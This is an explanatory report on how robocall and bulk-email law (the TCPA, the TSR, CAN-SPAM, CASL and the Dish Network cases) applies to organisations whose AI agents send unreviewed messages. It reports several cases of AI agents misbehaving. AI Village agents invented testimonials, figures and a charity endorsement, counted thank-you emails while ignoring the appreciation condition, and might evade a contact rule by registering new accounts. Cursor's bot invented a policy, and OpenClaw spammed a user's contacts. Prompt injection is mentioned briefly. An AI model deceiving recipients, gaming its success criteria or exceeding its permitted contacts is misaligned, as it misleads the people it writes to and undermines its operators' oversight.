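# Lessons from robocall and bulk email enforcement for overseeing messages sent by AI agents

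## The rules on automated calls and bulk email, and the AI agents that now send messages

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out steps. Companies now use AI agents to write and send emails and texts and to hold phone conversations. In this report, a deploying organisation is a company or public body that uses an AI agent in this way, and an unreviewed message is one that goes out before any person has read or heard it.

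For decades before AI agents began sending messages, firms used dialling machines, recordings and mailing software to reach more people than their staff could speak to. Legislators, regulators and courts have had to decide when a firm is responsible for a call or an email that nobody there checked. Much of the record of those decisions comes from the US rules on calls and email. Canada has a stricter law on commercial messages.

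### Calls and texts

The main US law on automated calls is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, writes the detailed rules and enforces them, and people who receive unlawful calls can also sue. The law centres on robocalls. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft order from September, uses that word for any call or text sent with an autodialer and any call with an artificial or prerecorded voice. Robocalls to a home line or mobile number require the recipient's prior express consent, except in an emergency or when an exemption applies.

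Sales calls require written consent, while a lower standard of consent generally applies to informational calls such as appointment reminders, as Scott, Conley and Apacible-Bernardo explain in *How the FCC and FTC regulate AI-powered robocalls*. The law also applies to callers abroad if the person they call is in the United States.

The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment* defines an autodialer narrowly, as equipment that can store or produce numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and then dial them. The Supreme Court read those words strictly in Facebook v. Duguid (2021), so a system that works through a stored list of customers generally falls outside the definition. An AI agent that texts existing customers from a list is therefore probably not making robocalls in the TCPA's sense, but one that phones them with a synthetic voice is.

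A person who receives an unlawful robocall can claim their actual loss or $500 per violation, whichever is greater. Under the U.S. Code, a court may triple the award, for example from $500 to $1,500, if the caller broke the law wilfully or knowingly. The total can be very large for a calling campaign, because recipients can sue together as a class. The law firm Cooley's *Seventh Circuit Holds Texts Not ‘Telephone Calls’ Under Key TCPA Provision* (2026) warns that even modest class actions can put millions of dollars at stake and that defendants often face pressure to settle meritless cases. Cooley advises companies and so has reason to stress these risks, but the arithmetic is correct, since 4,000 violations at $500 each come to $2 million.

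A separate part of the TCPA covers marketing calls to people who have asked not to get them. People can opt out by putting their number on the National Do Not Call Registry, which had 249.5 million active registrations at the end of 2023, or by telling a particular company to stop, and each company must keep its own list of those requests. Together these numbers form the company's suppression list, the list of people it must not contact. The do-not-call rules have exceptions, but they apply even when a human dials by hand, so a company cannot avoid them by arguing that its equipment is not an autodialer. To sue under this part, a person must have received more than one prohibited call within 12 months by or on behalf of the same entity.

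Sales calls also come under the Telemarketing Sales Rule (TSR), which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, issued in 1995. The FTC and state attorneys general enforce it. It applies to any plan or campaign to sell goods or services, or to raise charitable donations, through more than one interstate call. It binds both the seller and the telemarketer, and according to the FTC's guide to the rule, it applies whether they use old equipment or the newest technology. The TSR has its own do-not-call provisions and also governs what callers say. For instance, they must disclose the cost and must not misrepresent the product.

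The FTC cannot regulate calls that banks, non-profit organisations and common carriers such as airlines make themselves, but it can regulate contractors that call for them. Calls to businesses were long mostly exempt from the rule. In March 2024, the FTC extended the rule's protections against fraud to these calls, as Scott and colleagues report.

The FTC can ask a court for far more per violation than a private plaintiff can claim under the TCPA. The maximum, which dates from January 2025, is $53,088, according to the federal regulation in eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) confirms that this maximum applies to the TSR. Agencies normally raise their penalties each year with inflation, but there was no adjustment for 2026, as the Federal Maritime Commission (2026)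 noted when it kept its own penalties at the 2025 level.

### Email

CAN-SPAM, the 2003 US law on commercial email, has the opposite default. A firm may email strangers to sell something without their consent, as long as it follows certain rules. The sender's name and routing information must be accurate, and the subject line must not mislead. The email must also make clear that it is an advertisement, give a postal address and include a working way to opt out of further emails. The sender must honor an opt-out request within 10 business days.

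The law covers all commercial email, including email between businesses, whether it goes to one person or a million. Receipts, delivery notices and other messages about an existing transaction are exempt from most of its requirements, but their routing information must still be truthful.

Recipients cannot sue under CAN-SPAM. The FTC does most of the enforcement, but state attorneys general and internet access providers can also bring cases. Because the law treats a violation like a breach of an FTC trade rule, the maximum penalty of $53,088 also applies here, for each email.

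Canada's anti-spam law (CASL), most of which took effect in 2014, requires senders to have the recipient's consent before they send emails, texts and similar messages that encourage someone to take part in a commercial activity. The consent can be express or inferred from the relationship, for example from a purchase within the past two years. Each message must identify the sender and include a way to unsubscribe. The Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission, the country's telecoms regulator, can impose penalties of up to C$10 million per violation on an organisation and C$1 million on an individual. A sender that took proper care to avoid the violation has a due diligence defence, similar to the safe harbours in the US call rules, which excuse some errors by callers with set procedures in place. CASL also applies to messages sent into Canada from abroad, so a US firm that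 emails a customer in Toronto has to comply.

Both email laws apply whether a person or a machine wrote the message. A misleading subject line, for example, violates CAN-SPAM in either case. This is largely why the existing rules cover AI-written email without a special ruling.

### AI voices, and courts that disagree with the FCC

For calls, it does matter whether a machine is speaking, because the TCPA's consent rule depends on the use of an "artificial or prerecorded voice". Congress chose those words in 1991, before anyone sold software that could hold a conversation. In February 2024, the FCC announced a unanimous ruling that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the TCPA.

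Voters had just received recorded calls, days before the New Hampshire presidential primary, in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote. The FCC traced the calls to a carrier, Lingo Telecom, and ordered it to stop carrying illegal traffic. As Cooley explains in *FCC: AI-Generated Robocalls Illegal Under the TCPA*, the calls also displayed a false phone number. That alone made them illegal, so the agency did not have to decide whether the cloned voice was unlawful too.

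The FCC normally has to publish a proposal and take comments before it makes a new rule. Its inquiry into AI calls, opened in November 2023, contained no proposal, so the agency's ruling could only clarify existing law. Because it made no new rule, the ruling took effect at once. Most parties accepted that it changed nothing, since a cloned voice is another way of simulating a human one. When an organisation's AI agent phones someone, the call needs the same consent as a recorded call and must identify the caller.

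The ruling does not require callers to mention AI. In August 2024, the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) proposed that callers using an AI-generated voice disclose this at the start of the call. Callers asking for consent would have to explain that it may include consent to AI-generated calls, and senders of autodialed texts with AI-generated content would have to give a similar explanation.

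More than two years later, these still appear to be proposals. Shankaran (2026), the founder of the calling-software vendor CallSphere, wrote that the FCC had not turned them into a binding rule as of May 2026, and there is no sign that it has adopted or withdrawn them since. ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the FCC was taking comments on a petition to loosen the rules. The petition, from the conservative group Club for Growth, would let political callers use artificial voices in calls to mobile phones without consent. It asks for a waiver, which would make little sense if the TCPA did not cover AI voices.

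Courts also give the FCC's reading of the TCPA less weight than they did in 2024. Under the Hobbs Act, challenges to most FCC orders must be filed directly in a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Leveling—or Blowing Up—the Hobbs Act Playing Field?*, 2025). Many trial judges had concluded that after those 60 days they had to accept the FCC's interpretation, even in a lawsuit between private parties.

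*McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation* was such a lawsuit, over unsolicited faxes, which the TCPA also restricts. While the case was under way, the FCC decided that the law did not cover faxes that arrive through an online service. The trial judge followed the agency and broke up the class, which left the chiropractic practice with a claim worth about $6,000. On 20 June 2025 the Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. According to SCOTUSblog's summary of the holding, district courts must interpret the statute for themselves while giving the agency's view "appropriate respect". The decision can hurt callers as well as help them, since the FCC's reading had favoured the defendant in this case, and it makes outcomes harder to predict for both sides.

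A year after McLaughlin, in Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin considered complaints about marketing texts for home sleep tests that kept coming after people had replied "STOP" or joined the national registry. It ruled on 14 July 2026 that they could not sue under the do-not-call part of the TCPA, which gives that right to someone who has received a "telephone call". The judges reasoned that in 1991 a telephone was an instrument for reproducing sounds, and a text makes none. The FCC had long treated texts as calls, but Kelley Drye's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not Calls Under TCPA's DNC Provision* reports that the court found it was no longer bound by the agency's guidance after McLaughlin. Four other appeals courts have reached the opposite conclusion, and Cooley thinks the Supreme Court may take up the question.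 Indiana and Wisconsin also have state do-not-call laws that expressly cover texts.

The AI voice ruling would probably survive the same treatment. Synthetic speech reaches the listener as sound, and a voice generated by software is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word, in 1991 as much as now. A judge who gave the FCC no deference could easily reach the same answer. A duty to disclose AI would be more open to challenge if the FCC ever adopted one, because the agency would have to derive it from a statute that never mentions AI.

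### How an AI agent sends a message

The sequence is broadly the same across products. An employee first gives the AI agent a standing instruction, for example to write to every customer whose contract ends within 30 days and offer a renewal. The agent then looks up names, addresses, past purchases and, if the company has recorded it properly, who has consented to what in the company's customer database. A language model uses the instruction and one customer's details to draft a message for that customer. The agent passes the draft to a sending tool, which is software that hands the recipient and text to an email or phone service for delivery. When the customer replies, the agent reads the reply and decides what to do, such as answer a question, book an appointment, refer the matter to an employee or add the person to the suppression list.

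On a phone call, all this happens faster. Software turns the customer's speech into text, the model writes an answer, and a synthetic voice speaks it. The cycle repeats until someone hangs up, so the model writes most of the wording during the call.

A person could step in at several of these points. Checking the instruction takes little work, since one instruction may govern thousands of messages, but it does not show what the model will write for any particular customer. Someone could also check the contact data, which contains many of the costliest mistakes. A call to a person who never consented is unlawful however polite and accurate it is, and a reviewer could not tell from the recording alone that consent was missing. For emails and texts, the company could hold each draft until an employee approves it. For calls, an employee can only listen live or play the recording later, which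 is too late to keep the customer from hearing a mistake.

Approving every draft is the most thorough of these checks, and the first that firms drop as volume rises. Suppose a firm sells home heating service plans, mostly in the United States but also to some customers in Canada. Each month its AI agent sends 40,000 emails and places 10,000 calls, some to remind people of appointments and some to sell renewals. Its staff have time to review 500 of these 50,000 messages, or 1%. If checking an email against the customer's record takes two minutes and checking a call takes three, checking everything would take about 1,830 hours a month, the work of eleven or twelve full-time employees. Hiring them would remove much of the firm's reason for using an AI agent.

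Penalties can add up quickly because the law sets them per message, and 49,500 of the firm's messages go out each month without anyone on its staff reading or hearing them. If the database wrongly marks 200 people as having agreed to sales calls and the AI agent phones each of them once, the firm owes them $100,000 under the TCPA, or as much as $300,000 if a court finds that it acted wilfully or knowingly. If one email in a thousand has a misleading subject line, that makes 40 emails a month and a theoretical maximum penalty of about $2.1 million under CAN-SPAM, though the FTC could seek far less.

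## How messages written by an AI agent differ from a marketing campaign

Before it used an AI agent, the heating firm would have sent its renewal offers as a campaign, meaning one approved text or call script for many recipients. The text may have blanks for a name, a date and a price, and the firm may test two subject lines. But someone has written every sentence in advance, and a manager can read them all in a few minutes. Whoever approves the text in effect approves all 40,000 emails. Most remaining errors would come from the contact list or the data that fills the blanks, which the firm can check separately.

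An AI agent writes each message anew, so two customers with identical contracts may get different emails. Sometimes it also picks the recipients. *Laying it on thick* (Robin Sloan, 2026) describes a sharp rise in emails that look like they came from a single instruction to find 500 people to whom the user should promote a new project, write each of them a custom email and send it from the user's account. A user who gives that instruction has not approved the list of recipients or any of the 500 emails.

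AI agents also answer replies, so the recipient's words help determine the next message, which was never the case with mailing software. This gives attackers a way to manipulate the agent. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) warns about prompt injection, in which an attacker disguises a malicious command as a legitimate instruction to get personal data out of an AI agent.

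None of this requires specialist software any more. *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026), an August entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, reports that users can now let Claude send, answer and forward Gmail messages without their confirmation. The entry lists the feature as a potential risk and records no harm from it.

### What approval no longer covers

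Suppose the heating firm's template wrongly promises a free boiler repair. All 40,000 customers get the false promise, but anyone who reads one copy can catch it, and the firm can send the whole list the same correction. If an AI agent instead makes that promise in 40 of its 40,000 emails, someone who opens one at random has a one in a thousand chance of seeing the problem. After a customer complains, the firm still has to find the other 39.

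The faults are also more varied. An email can get a fact wrong or make a promise the firm never authorised. It can be accurate but have the wrong tone, like a cheerful sales pitch sent to someone who has just reported a death in the family. Or it can be a good email sent to someone who should not have received one.

Messages written by an AI agent can also disclose confidential information. Outlook Business reported in November 2025 on an email to Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, that disclosed confidential terms of a possible acquisition. An AI agent then apologised for the leak in a second email. The story rests on Vembu's account, and some readers suspected that a person had written both emails as a bluff. Still, an AI agent with access to a company's files can put almost anything from them into an email, including another bidder's terms, which no marketing template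 would contain.

### The AI Village emails

The fullest public record of AI agents writing to strangers comes from the AI Village, an experiment that the non-profit Sage has run since April 2025. Each agent has its own computer and Gmail account, and they all share a group chat. Staff give the agents a new goal most weeks and publish the agents' activity.

In the autumn of 2025, the goals of the AI agents in the AI Village project included reducing global poverty and creating a popular puzzle game. The agents built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and later a game, and promoted both by email. According to the project's own account, *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, four versions of Claude tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained false statements. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only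 a few dozen emails reached anyone.

Some of the false statements can be traced to their origin. The charity Heifer International rejected the benefits tool in two replies. One AI agent told the others that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and the others repeated this. After dozens of emails, the claim had become that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. The agent that wrote this had both the rejection and the false claim in its memory.

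The game emails went wrong more gradually. Most of the Claude models stuck to the facts for the first five to ten emails, then began to invent users, testimonials and engagement figures. A manager who checked only the first five drafts would have read the most accurate ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven emails, all of them truthful. The fault rate (the share of messages that break a law or the sender's own rules) may therefore depend heavily on the model, but seven emails are far too few to establish that. Gemini might also have started inventing things if it had sent dozens.

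Staff let the outreach continue after that. On 22 December 2025 they asked ten AI agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could, counting only acts that the recipient had confirmed appreciating. The agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to developers and educators, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025). By Christmas Day they had counted 157 acts, although only one warm reply had been confirmed. The agents meticulously checked that each email had been sent, which was easy to verify, but largely ignored the condition about appreciation.

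A model wrote that summary, which carries a warning that it may be inaccurate. The warning is fair, because another of AI Digest's automatic summaries includes the claim that charities sent "zero responses" to the poverty emails, when Heifer had sent two. An organisation that relies on AI-written reports about its AI agents' messages may have the same problem.

One of the Christmas emails went to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. The developer Simon Willison reconstructed the events from the project's logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (2025). An AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address in the data attached to a code change on GitHub. It then typed a six-paragraph thank-you note and sent it about six minutes after logging the address. The note was polite, factually accurate and labelled as coming from an AI system, but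 Pike was furious and said so publicly.

Two other well-known programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, complained by email. Staff then told the AI agents not to write to anyone who had not contacted them first, and added this to the agents' standing prompt. Adam Binksmith, who co-created the project, conceded that staff should probably have done so during the poverty goal.

By June 2026 the project had a stricter rule. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that before contacting a real person, an AI agent must submit the recipient and the text to staff, who approve the request only if the message would be of substantial value to the recipient. This restores approval of individual messages, but staff must decide on each request. Replies to people who wrote first need no approval. The rule also depends on the AI agents following it, since they have open access to a computer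 and could, as Willison points out, register a new webmail account. A company whose AI agent can only send through one tool can enforce such a rule more reliably, by making that tool refuse any message without an approval.

### Cursor's invented policy, and cases from 2026

In April 2025 some customers of Cursor, an AI coding tool made by Anysphere, were logged out whenever they switched devices. Those who asked support about it got an email from "Sam", a bot, saying that this was expected behaviour. eWeek quotes the supposed rule, which allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature", but Cursor had no such rule.

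Customers noticed the false answer before the company did and discussed it on Reddit and Hacker News. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Sharon Goldman, 2025) reports that some said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Cofounder Michael Truell apologised on Reddit. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* attributes the logouts to a bug in how the software handled sessions. The company refunded the customer who had raised the alarm and began to label support emails written by AI. It is unclear how many people received the false answer, but probably far fewer than read about it. One wrong reply about a policy can matter to every customer who has the same question.

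The incidents of 2026 are less well recorded. In February, Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reported that Chris Boyd, a software engineer, had given the open-source AI agent OpenClaw access to his iMessage account. The agent sent more than 500 messages to Boyd and his wife, and others to random contacts. Boyd was bound to notice because he was one of the main recipients. A company whose AI agent does the same to its customers may learn of it only from their complaints.

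In the other case, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI advocacy group Encode, received a press inquiry from a reporter called Michael Chen. It seemed slightly off because the questions were loaded and the only format offered was a written Q&A. Calvin passed it to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, who ran it through AI-detection software. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* reports that the email, the reporter and nearly all of the articles on his news site were machine-generated. Detection software makes mistakes, so its result for one email would be weak evidence, but the evidence that the reporter does not exist is stronger. By then the site had published almost 100 articles, with quotes from real people who presumably thought they were answering a journalist.

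### Which of these messages marketing law reaches

CAN-SPAM applies to an email whose primary purpose is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service. It has no minimum number of recipients and no exception for email sent to businesses, so a sales pitch that the heating firm's AI agent writes for one office manager has to meet the same requirements as a mass mailing.

Emails that mix service and sales are harder to classify when an AI agent writes each one. Under the FTC's test, an email that combines an appointment notice with an offer counts as commercial if the subject line would lead a reasonable recipient to expect an advertisement, or if the notice does not come mainly at the beginning. A lawyer can classify a campaign's template once, but an AI agent might open one reminder with the appointment and the next with a discount, so the same instruction could produce both an exempt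 message and a commercial one. The safest course is to include the opt-out link and postal address in every mixed email.

Yet CAN-SPAM would have applied to few, if any, of the messages in these incidents. The thank-you emails did not advertise anything. The messages about the benefits tool and the puzzle game were closer to advertising, but both were free projects of a non-profit, so promoting them was probably not commercial. Cursor's false answer concerned an existing subscription and came in reply to a question. Boyd's contacts got personal messages, and Calvin got a request for an interview. The email that the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) published in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* also offered nothing for sale. Its sender, a self-described autonomous AI agent, wrote to discuss signup-form questions meant to catch machines, including one hidden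 from people filling in the form.

Even if the AI Village emails were clearly commercial, CAN-SPAM would not fit them well. Its accuracy rules cover the routing information and the subject line. An invented endorsement in the body falls under the FTC's general power against deceptive business practices, which could also reach a company that misstates its own policy to customers, as Cursor did. If an email already breaks CAN-SPAM's main rules, generating the address automatically by combining names, letters or numbers is an aggravated violation. Congress was thinking of spammers who tried thousands of combinations at a mail provider, and it is arguable whether the made-up addresses, which were a language model's plausible guesses, count.

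Canada's anti-spam law (CASL) covers a message if even one of its purposes is to encourage commercial activity. If an AI agent adds a line about an upgrade to a friendly check-in, that line can bring the whole message under the law's consent rules.

The TSR covers phone calls only. Its definition of telemarketing refers to a "plan, program, or campaign", and telling an AI agent to phone a list of prospects fits that phrase even if no two calls are alike. The 2024 amendment extended the rule's protection against deception to businesses, but not its do-not-call provisions. The heating firm's AI agent could therefore phone a restaurant on the national registry without breaking the TSR, but not if it misstated the price of the plan. The TCPA's consent rule for artificial voices, which the FCC applied to AI voices in 2024, could still cover the call if the owner answers on a mobile phone, and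 it is not limited to sales calls.

### Duties to disclose that a message comes from an AI

Neither CAN-SPAM nor the TSR requires a sender to reveal that a machine wrote or spoke the words. Both focus on identifying the company behind the message. The FCC has proposed a disclosure rule for AI calls but has not adopted it, so in the United States the duty to disclose AI use comes mainly from state laws, which differ considerably.

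California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It was written with social media in mind and defines a bot as an automated online account, so it is unclear whether it covers ordinary email. For calls that play a prerecorded message, California has also required since 2025 that a live human voice first tell the person if the recording uses an AI-generated voice. This rule suits a campaign with a fixed recording but fits poorly with an AI agent that composes its side of the conversation during the call.

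Utah requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose this if the consumer clearly asks. Members of licensed professions must disclose it without being asked in high-risk interactions, such as giving medical or financial advice. A Maine law in force since September 2025 goes further. It bars businesses from using a chatbot or similar technology in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking they are dealing with a person, unless the business clearly tells them otherwise. Anysphere's use of "Sam" would have been a problem under the Maine law, while Utah's would have required disclosure only if a customer clearly asked.

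California's newer law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026, does not apply to bots used only for customer service.

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers, meaning companies that develop an AI system or put it on the market under their own name, to ensure that systems that interact directly with people inform them that they are dealing with an AI. This must happen at the latest at the first interaction, unless it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies. An organisation that buys an AI agent to send email is often not the provider, so the duty often does not fall on it. The phrase "interact directly" also clearly covers a support conversation, but less obviously a single email that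 nobody answers.

Some of these duties also apply only to messages about certain subjects. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes Luna, an AI agent that runs a shop for the company Andon Labs. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and did not always disclose that it was an AI. Laws like Maine's and Utah's would probably not help here, because a job applicant is not a consumer buying something, but the EU duty is not limited to consumer purchases.

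Disclosure would have helped Cursor's customers, who might have doubted the policy sooner if they had known a bot was describing it. It did not help Pike, whose email was labelled as AI-written. People can still object to a labelled message because it is unwelcome or incorrect.

### Whether the comparison with marketing misleads

Messages written by an AI agent arguably differ from a marketing campaign. Marketing law mostly deals with unwanted contact, mainly through consent, opt-outs and limits on who may be called. Cursor's customers had asked for an email. They would not have wanted to unsubscribe from support, and a perfect suppression list would not have prevented the false answer they received. The mistake resembled that of a badly trained employee, and the natural remedies are similar: better instructions, access to the right documents and a way to pass hard questions to a person.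 A company that treats its AI agent as a mailing tool may concentrate on consent records and fail to catch invented policies.

In the robocall and bulk email cases, a firm sends far more messages than anyone there reads, and each message costs so little that the firm has few reasons to hold back. Varying the wording does not change this, and wording was never the main reason for regulating bulk messages. Salespeople sometimes improvised on marketing calls, and the TSR still held sellers to rules about what they said. Spamhaus, which tracks spam and supplies blocklists to mail providers, describes senders who use language models to reword one basic message over and over, and still regards the result as spam. Willison makes a similar point about the AI Village. He thinks mistakes were bound to happen and that the real failing was letting AI agents email strangers without human review.

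emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* goes too far in this direction. The trade publication holds that any email sent without "a human-level decision" about sending it is almost certainly spam. An automatic reminder of an appointment that the customer booked is not spam, although nobody decides to send that particular one. A person did decide that everyone with an appointment should get a reminder, and that is usually enough when the rule fixes both the recipient and the content. It is not enough for "find 500 people".

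The AI Village case also suggests that individually written messages are less independent than they look. The claim about Heifer spread through the group chat and the AI agents' notes until it appeared in dozens of emails, much like template text, except that nobody had approved it. A firm that reads its AI agent's stored notes as well as its outgoing messages might catch such a claim early.

The comparison is strongest for outreach, where the AI agent starts the conversation, and weaker for replies. The heating firm's renewal offers raise nearly all the old problems of consent and volume, while its answer to a customer who asks if the plan covers a cracked heat exchanger mainly needs to be correct. The AI Village's rule makes the same distinction, requiring approval for outreach but not for replies. That makes sense for a project whose worst complaints were about unwanted contact. A company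 with paying customers has more to lose from a wrong reply, as Cursor found, and should not exempt replies from checking just because the customer wrote first.

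## When an unread message counts as the organisation's own

If the heating firm's AI agent phones someone who has asked not to get calls, the firm may argue that nobody there knew about the call. Dish Network, a US satellite television company, offered a similar defence for calls that other businesses made to sell its service. It lost on nearly every point of liability in a federal appeals court in United States v. Dish Network (2020).

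### Dish and its order-entry retailers

Dish sold subscriptions through its own staff, hired call centres and thousands of local shops. It also had about 50 "order-entry retailers", which sold by phone across the country and typed each order straight into Dish's computer system. Dish then completed the sale and installed the equipment, according to the trial judge's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (Myerscough, 2017). The retailer earned a commission for each new customer.

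The US government and four states sued Dish in 2009. After a five-week trial, Myerscough found that Dish and its retailers had committed more than 65 million violations of the TSR, the TCPA and state laws. Dish's own staff and call centres committed some of these, but the appeal mainly concerned four order-entry retailers. They phoned people on the national do-not-call registry and people who had already asked them to stop. They also made "abandoned" calls, in which someone answers and no salesperson comes on the line within two seconds.

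A legal agent is a person or firm that acts on behalf of another, called the principal, and under its control. The principal must answer for wrongs that its legal agent commits while doing the job. Dish's contracts stated that the retailers were not its agents, but Easterbrook (2020), writing for the appeals court in *United States of America v. DISH Network L.L.C*, wrote that such a clause cannot change the actual relationship. The retailers had to follow Dish's "Business Rules", which Dish could rewrite at any time for any reason or none. They also held no stock and resold nothing. Dish therefore had complete control over their work, which made them its legal agents.

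Dish also argued that its contracts required the retailers to obey the law. It relied on Bridgeview v. Clark, which the same court had decided in 2016. In that case, a small hearing-aid business asked a marketing firm to send unsolicited advertising faxes to about 100 recipients around Terre Haute, Indiana. The firm sent them, then sent more than 4,500 others around Indiana and the surrounding states without its client's knowledge or permission. The court held the client liable only for the 100 faxes.

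Easterbrook pointed out that the 100 faxes the client authorized were also unlawful, so legality cannot explain why it was liable for those and not the rest. The client escaped liability for the rest because it had never authorized the marketing firm to send them. It also gained nothing from them, since it sold nothing outside Terre Haute. Dish's retailers, by contrast, had authority to sell by phone nationwide, and Dish profited from their sales. A general instruction to obey the law does not narrow that authority.

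Dish also had to honour do-not-call requests across all the retailers. Under the TSR, a request to stop covers calls "by or on behalf of" the seller, and Dish and its order-entry retailers together counted as one seller. Otherwise a household could have kept receiving calls for the same service, each from a different retailer. A company that runs one AI agent for support and another for sales is in much the same position, because a customer who asks either agent to stop sales calls has made that request to the company.

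### Each call is a violation

Dish tried to limit the penalty by arguing that its failure to coordinate the lists was one continuing violation, which the law penalizes by the day. The maximum was then $10,000 a day, so even ten years of violations would have brought a penalty of only $36.5 million. The court rejected the argument because the rule forbids calling people who have asked not to be called, and does not require sellers to coordinate their lists. Each such call was therefore a separate violation.

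By this reasoning, one bad instruction to an AI agent can produce a separate violation for every message the agent sends. But failing to supervise the agent does not itself violate these rules. A company that reads none of its agent's messages breaks them only when an unlawful message goes out.

### What Dish had to know

Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, a court can impose a civil penalty for breaking the TSR only if the violator knew, or should have known from the circumstances, that the conduct was unlawful. Dish argued that it had not known of each individual call. The court applied imputed knowledge, which treats a principal as knowing what its legal agent knows. Because the retailers knew they were placing millions of calls to win customers for Dish, the law treated Dish as knowing it too.

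Dish's belief that the disclaimer in its contracts would protect it did not help it either. The court expected a large national company with good lawyers to know the basics of agency law. The court also did not excuse Dish for misreading the exception for existing customers, which lasts 18 months from the customer's last payment. Dish had counted from the day it disconnected the customer's service.

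The TSR also forbids a seller to "cause" a telemarketer to break the rules, and Myerscough had found that Dish did so simply by engaging the retailers. Easterbrook doubted this. He reasoned that hiring a contractor causes calls, but not necessarily unlawful ones. Some retailers will also break the speed limit, he argued, but nobody would say that Dish caused the speeding by trying to sell television. He left the meaning of "cause" open because Dish was liable as principal anyway. The court also overturned a finding that Dish had "substantially assisted" one of the retailers, since a company cannot assist itself.

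Dish did not challenge any of the trial court's factual findings, including that it knew about the retailers' unlawful calls. The decision is therefore weaker authority for a case in which the company did not actually know about the calls. Imputed knowledge would still count against such a company, but the court did not have to decide Dish's case on imputed knowledge alone.

### From $280 million to $210 million

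At $10,000 per violation, the maximum was about $660 billion. Judge Myerscough awarded 20% of Dish's annual profit, which came to $280 million, or roughly $4 per violation. The appeals court vacated the award, holding that a court should start from the harm done, then multiply it to account for the many violations that nobody catches.

In December 2020 Dish settled for $210 million, of which $126 million went to the federal government and $84 million to the states. According to the Department of Justice's *DISH Network to Pay $210 Million for Telemarketing Violations*, the federal share exceeded the total that all earlier violators of the Telemarketing Sales Rule had paid the government. Dish remained under a 2017 court order that restricts its telemarketing.

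The settlement works out at about $3.20 per violation. At that rate, the heating firm would pay less than $130 for its 40 misleading subject lines, instead of the theoretical maximum of $2.1 million. Courts do not apply a fixed rate, and a small case may well cost more per message, but the published maximum is a poor guide to what a company pays the government.

Private lawsuits can cost far more per call. In Krakauer v. Dish Network (2019), another federal appeals court upheld a verdict over calls by Satellite Systems Network, one of the same four retailers. Thomas Krakauer was on the national registry and complained to Dish in 2009, but the retailer kept calling. The jury awarded $400 for each of about 51,000 calls. The trial judge tripled the total to about $61 million because Dish had broken the law wilfully or knowingly.

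Dish's handling of complaints counted heavily against it. In 2009 it had promised 46 state attorneys general that it would monitor its retailers and discipline those that broke the rules. But when people complained, it dealt with them one by one, for example by telling the retailer not to phone that person again, and did not investigate whether the retailer was following the do-not-call rules in general. The courts saw this as choosing to ignore violations.

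A company could easily repeat this mistake with an AI agent. If a customer forwards an email containing an offer the agent invented, the quickest response is to apologise and correct it. But if nobody searches the agent's other sent emails for the same offer, the company has done roughly what Dish did. Searching emails is, however, much easier than finding out what a retailer's call centre has been doing.

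### Who sends an email under CAN-SPAM

The CAN-SPAM Act places most of its duties on whoever "initiates" a commercial email. A person initiates an email by originating or transmitting it, or by "procuring" it, which means intentionally paying or inducing someone else to send it on their behalf. The intent concerns the sending, so a company that hires a mailing firm cannot avoid liability by showing that it never wanted the email to be unlawful. Several parties can initiate the same email.

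A company that runs its own AI agent originates the emails the agent sends, just as it would with ordinary mailing software. It does not procure them, because an AI agent is not "another person". If the company pays a vendor whose AI agent sends the emails, the company procures them and the vendor originates them, and both have to comply.

### The argument applied to AI agents

The Dish reasoning can be extended to AI agents in a few steps:

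1. A principal answers for the unlawful messages that its legal agent sends while doing its job.
2. Control, and whose behalf the work is on, make someone a legal agent. A disclaimer does not change that.
3. A deploying organisation controls its AI agent at least as fully as Dish controlled its retailers.
4. The AI agent sends messages on the organisation's behalf, and the organisation gets the benefit.
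5. So the organisation answers for the AI agent's unlawful messages, even if no employee has read them.

The third step looks strong. The heating firm can rewrite its standing instruction at any time, much as Dish could rewrite its Business Rules, and it can also switch the AI agent off. Some of Dish's retailers ignored its instructions, but the case depended on Dish's right to control them, not on how well it used that right. The heating firm's control therefore seems sufficient even though a language model may not follow its instructions.

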